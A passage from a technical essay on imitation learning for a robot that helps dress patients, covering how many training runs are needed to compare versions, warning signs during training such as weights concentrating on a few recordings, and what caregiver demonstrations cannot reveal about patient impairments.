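To use the formula, the makers need to estimate the spread from a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten runs, while Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 because small pilots tend to underestimate the spread. In one of their examples, an estimate 40% too low leads to 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two versions to have different spreads, and advise against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 20 runs.

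Using the same seeds for both versions takes no extra work but may not help much. Reveron-Fonseca needed 43 paired runs to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. From the spread of each agent's results, I calculate that unpaired testing would have required about 45 runs.

The choice of measure makes a much bigger difference. Reveron-Fonseca needed only 9 paired runs to detect a 5-point difference in average success during training. This measure suits demonstrations because their main benefit may come early, although it combines how fast an agent learns with how well it performs at the end. Classifying each agent as having learned the task or not was far less reliable. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would have taken 93 runs, and retesting the same trained agents changed the classification for 8 out of 30. Claims that a robot "reaches 80% success in half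 the time" may have the same problem, because they also depend on when a noisy curve crosses a threshold.

Testing one trained robot on more patients can't replace training more robots. Zhao's 30 test runs per condition, for example, all used the same original controller. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one type of robot policy did worse with 100 demonstrations than the trend suggested, but the researchers had trained it only twice per dataset size, so they couldn't tell whether the dip was real.

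More training runs also can't make up for too few test patients. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that with 64 test maps, no number of runs could determine the memory-free agent's success on new maps to within 5 percentage points.

### Signs of failure during training

**The imitation score rises while the reward falls.** The robot is copying the recordings more closely but doing its job worse. The fixed matching objective can cause this when $\lambda$ is too high. The recommender-system imitator, which had no reward to correct it, failed in the same way.

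The makers should therefore plot the task reward separately from the augmented reward, which can rise while the robot gets worse at the task. If the two curves diverge, they can copy the policy at that point and continue training the copy without the penalty ($\lambda=0$). If the copy's task reward recovers and the original's doesn't, the penalty probably caused the drop.

If the matching penalty is near zero for every policy, the recordings don't help the robot choose. The makers can check this by calculating the penalty for a policy that acts at random and for one that treats each patient as if they had a different impairment. If the random policy has almost no penalty, the recordings rule out very little. If only the policy with the wrong impairments has almost no penalty, the recordings can still rule out useless movements.

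A poorly trained network can also make the penalty look small, so a low penalty is informative only if the network can distinguish the caregiver's recordings from scrambled ones. The divergence should also be compared with its maximum, since a $\chi^2$ divergence of 0.1 is close to the maximum for the blended data that Tennenholtz and colleagues used.

**The weights gather on a few recordings.** The effective sample size measures this concentration. For weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, it is

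$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 100 equally weighted recordings it is 100. Suppose instead that 5 of them share 90% of the weight equally and the other 95 share the remaining 10%. Then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{5\times0.18^2+95\times(0.10/95)^2}\approx\frac{1}{0.1621}\approx6.2.$$

The robot is in effect imitating about six recordings, so their quirks can strongly affect its behavior. For example, the caregiver may pause before starting to move. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, policies of one type from different training runs differed mainly in whether the robot arm started moving at all, apparently because some had learned more strongly than others to copy the idle time at the start of the recordings.

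A low effective sample size can be correct. In the earlier example, where tremor was four times as common in deployment as in the recordings, the correct weights gave about 31. But if the search gives 6 when the largest plausible shift would give 31, it has probably fitted random variation. The makers can remove the five dominant recordings and repeat the training to see how much the result depends on them.

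A high effective sample size doesn't prove success either. Weights drawn uniformly at random for 100 recordings have an effective sample size of about 50, but they barely change the mix of patients. The makers should therefore also add up the weight on each impairment.

### What the demonstrations can't show

When the contexts are missing, nobody can verify the support condition from the recordings alone. If the recordings show only holds $b$ and $c$, it may be that no patient ever needed hold $d$, or that the caregiver never met the patients who did. More recordings from the same clinic would not tell us which. The recordings also can't show how far the mix of patients has shifted, or whether the caregiver had the same goal as the robot.

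An admissions register from the caregiver's clinic could bound the shift and show whether the support condition holds, but it has to cover the patients in the recordings. If the makers kept only the smoothest dressings, patients with tremor might appear in the register but not in the data.

If there is no register, the makers could look for signs of each impairment in the recorded movements, as in the earlier method for reconstructing the context. Suppose their detector recognises 80% of tremors in deployment and finds none in 300 recordings. By a standard approximation, they can be 95% confident that fewer than $3/(300\times0.8)=1.25\%$ of the recorded patients had tremor. But an experienced caregiver may steady the arm and hide the tremor, so they should also test the detector on patients being dressed by a caregiver.

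If the caregiver is still available, a few new demonstrations that record each patient's impairment would be more direct evidence. The makers can also test the recorded techniques on each kind of patient in deployment, with a human ready to take over. If none of the techniques works for patients with tremor, the caregiver may never have treated such patients, or the dynamics may have changed. Either way, the robot should stop imitating the recordings for that group and learn from reward instead.
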